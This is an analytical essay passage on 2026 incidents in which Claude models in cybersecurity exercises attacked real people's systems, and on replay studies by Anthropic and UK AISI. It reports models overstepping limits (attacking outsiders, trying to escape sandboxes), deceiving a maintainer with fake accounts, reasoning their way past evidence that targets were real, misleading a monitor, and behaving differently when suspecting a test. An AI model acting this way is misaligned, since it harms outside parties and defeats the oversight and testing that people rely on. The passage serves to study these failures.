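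A short rule has done better in a different kind of test. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play three games about contributing to a common good, avoiding a shared loss and managing a limited resource. Instructions gave the models 24 sets of priorities. For each set, the researchers jointly estimated how much weight the model put on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment, and its decision habits, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating its last move or choosing at random. Armstrong and Mindermann analysed this same division into reward and planner, and it depends on the researchers' assumptions about which habits are possible.

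The preferences Abels and colleagues estimated from one game helped predict play in the others, so something about the models' priorities carried over. Preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tasks, ten established and five designed for the study, did not consistently predict play in the games, although the tasks covered the same four concerns. In the games, the model had to trade off several concerns at once while playing against a partner over one or more rounds, whereas most of the separate tasks isolated a single concern in a one-off choice. A single set of preferences may therefore predict a model's behaviour across tasks with a similar structure but fail when the structure changes.

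## Claude models in the 2026 cybersecurity tests

In 2026, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests attacked computer systems that belonged to real people and companies. Most of the models had described their targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, later replayed the tests with altered details to find out what the models' conduct depended on. In these replays, one model kept attacking under conditions where, if asked, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. A single set of preferences already fits language models less well when their task changes, and here the model's conduct differed from its own judgement within one task.

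### Real targets in simulated exercises

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

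| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name | Part of a replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | Real, but included in the exercise |
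| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after trying and failing to abandon a task that had become impossible | Part of the exercise |

In UK AISI's July test, by contrast, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. UK AISI ran one exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used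 Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Discounting the evidence

At first, Anthropic largely accepted the models' own explanations. In July it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

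Anthropic's researchers showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during its incident, one result at a time. The fresh instances judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the results as part of the simulation. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. In the rest it did not address whether the systems were real.

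Part of this gap is reasonable, because the original instance had read that it was offline, while the fresh ones saw no instructions. But as the evidence built up, Mythos 5 should have grown more doubtful that it was offline, and it grew less doubtful instead. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did.

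### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

UK AISI used replays to test whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. A long exercise produces more text than a model can read at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed wording that described real people as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, that the attack would have real consequences, and that it would not lead to the flag.

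The researchers tested ten models with nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16. They ran 25 replays at each number, or 225 per model. Another AI system simulated the results of the models' actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers gave each model the same summaries and asked it about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 replays. A model that attacked 90% of the time would do this about one time in 14. Mythos 5 usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

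Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than the other models for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers also use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the attack go ahead, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning".

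### What stopped the models and what did not

Anthropic's replays of its own incidents varied the kind of information as well as the amount.

| Model | Change to the record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | Said that it might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise as often as before, about 45% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry it out |
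| Mythos 5 | A user's reminder to stay within the exercise | Stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before, but 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Still acted against the company 67% of the time, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the company 23% of the time, mostly by only reading data |
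| Internal research model | An opening sentence inserted into its own reasoning | Stopped every time if the sentence said the target was real, and never if it said the target was simulated |

### Indifference, inconsistency or belief

One explanation is that Mythos 5 has a single procedure that pursues its task and gives little weight to harm. If so, practical obstacles should affect its behavior, but learning that a target is real should not. The 16 clarifications and the technical signs fit this prediction, as does another experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, which used 100 simulated scenarios. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in that experiment, it mainly cited practical barriers in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 and later Claude models mainly cited harm or the limits of the exercise.

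But a procedure aimed only at completing the task should also drop an attack that cannot help with it, and according to one of the clarifications, this attack could not help. Indifference doesn't explain why the model kept arguing that its targets were fake, either. Its obedience to "DO NOT ATTACK" is less informative, because an order can change the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest instead that a model may behave differently when it answers than when it acts, because its safety training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This predicts their main result, that new information changes the answers but not the actions. It fits less well with Anthropic's incident, in which Mythos 5's answers became less accurate as the attack went on. Asking the model a question was also not enough to bring out better judgement. When it did concede some chance of real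 harm and Anthropic's researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

How much of its own recent work a model has in its context may matter more than whether it is answering or acting. The reminder about the limits of the exercise lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own work. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

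On a third view, the model has one policy that depends on whether it believes the situation is real. It attacks targets it believes are simulated and leaves alone people it believes are real. If so, convincing it that a target is real should stop it, as happened with the internal research model. Anthropic also ran a simulated exercise 150 times with Mythos 5, and the model never took a severely harmful action while describing both the systems and the people as real.

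Mythos 5 kept attacking after 16 clarifications, which is a difficulty for this view. Its answers suggest that it believed the clarifications, though a defender of the view can reply that it did not, and there is no reliable way to check. Anthropic used tools for interpreting a network's internal activity and found signs that the surroundings were real in 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called them simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

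The belief may also depend on the task. If a model adopts whatever belief lets it continue, the belief does not independently explain its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards applies here too, since the same behavior could come from a system that cares about harm but misjudges the facts, or from one that judges the facts correctly and does not care about harm.

None of these explanations covers every model. The internal research model's conduct depended on whether it believed the target was real, although without an inserted sentence it rarely stopped, even when it could see a real company's name. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, and its conduct depended on whether it thought it had permission. Mythos 5 seems to have continued on its course unless something blunt and recent contradicted it. The rule for Mythos 5 is short and fits the replays, but it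 comes from looking at the results, so it still needs testing on new cases.

### Why newer models attacked less

In the 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

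XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organisations disagree about the cause of the improvement. Anthropic credits training. It compared the released Mythos 5 with another version developed from the same midpoint of training but with more alignment exercises, such as impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. On a 1–10 scale, with 10 the most biased reasoning, the released model averaged 4.1 and the other version 2.8. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate better alignment from better recognition of tests. Anthropic's comparison doesn't resolve this problem, because Anthropic scored both versions in simulated scenarios that a model might also recognise.

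### From test results to real use

Like Newcomb's predictor, a tester relies on the model's policy staying the same after the examination. Suppose a model suspects a test in a proportion p of test runs. If it attacks at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it does not, the tester observes

pa + (1 − p)b.

If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, its attack rate there will be close to b. With p = 0.9, a = 0 and b = 10%, the model attacks in only 1% of test runs, a tenth of its rate in real use. Tests can also overstate the rate. With p still 0.9, a model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation (a = 10%, b = 0) will attack in 9% of test runs and almost never in real use.

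Testers cannot easily correct for this by discarding the runs in which a model voices suspicion. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs while it was working, but when asked afterwards, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time. Either it had some suspicions that it did not write down, or the question prompted them. GPT-6 Astra poses a different problem because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

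A model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated is still dangerous if it often mistakes reality for a simulation. Anthropic suggests that its models may be prone to this mistake because so much of their training takes place in simulations. OpenAI has reported signs of this mistake in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count harmful conduct as evidence of a fault even when the model says it is in a simulation.

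The mistake can also mislead systems that monitor a model. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Absolute rates depend heavily on how the tester builds the simulation. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of UK AISI's runs, but took a severely harmful action in 31% of Anthropic's. Anthropic's measure covers more kinds of action, and the AI system that ran its scenarios was trying to provoke misconduct.

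### How unusual the settings were

All the incidents happened in exercises where a model was told to hack something and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe. The company considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth.

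The underlying behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic simulated ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Most of the replays began when an attack was already planned or under way, so they are better evidence of whether a model will abandon an attack than of whether it will start one. UK AISI's 100 scenarios are more informative about starting, because they opened with a record of failed attempts at the exercise itself. Mythos 5 still attacked an outsider in most of them.
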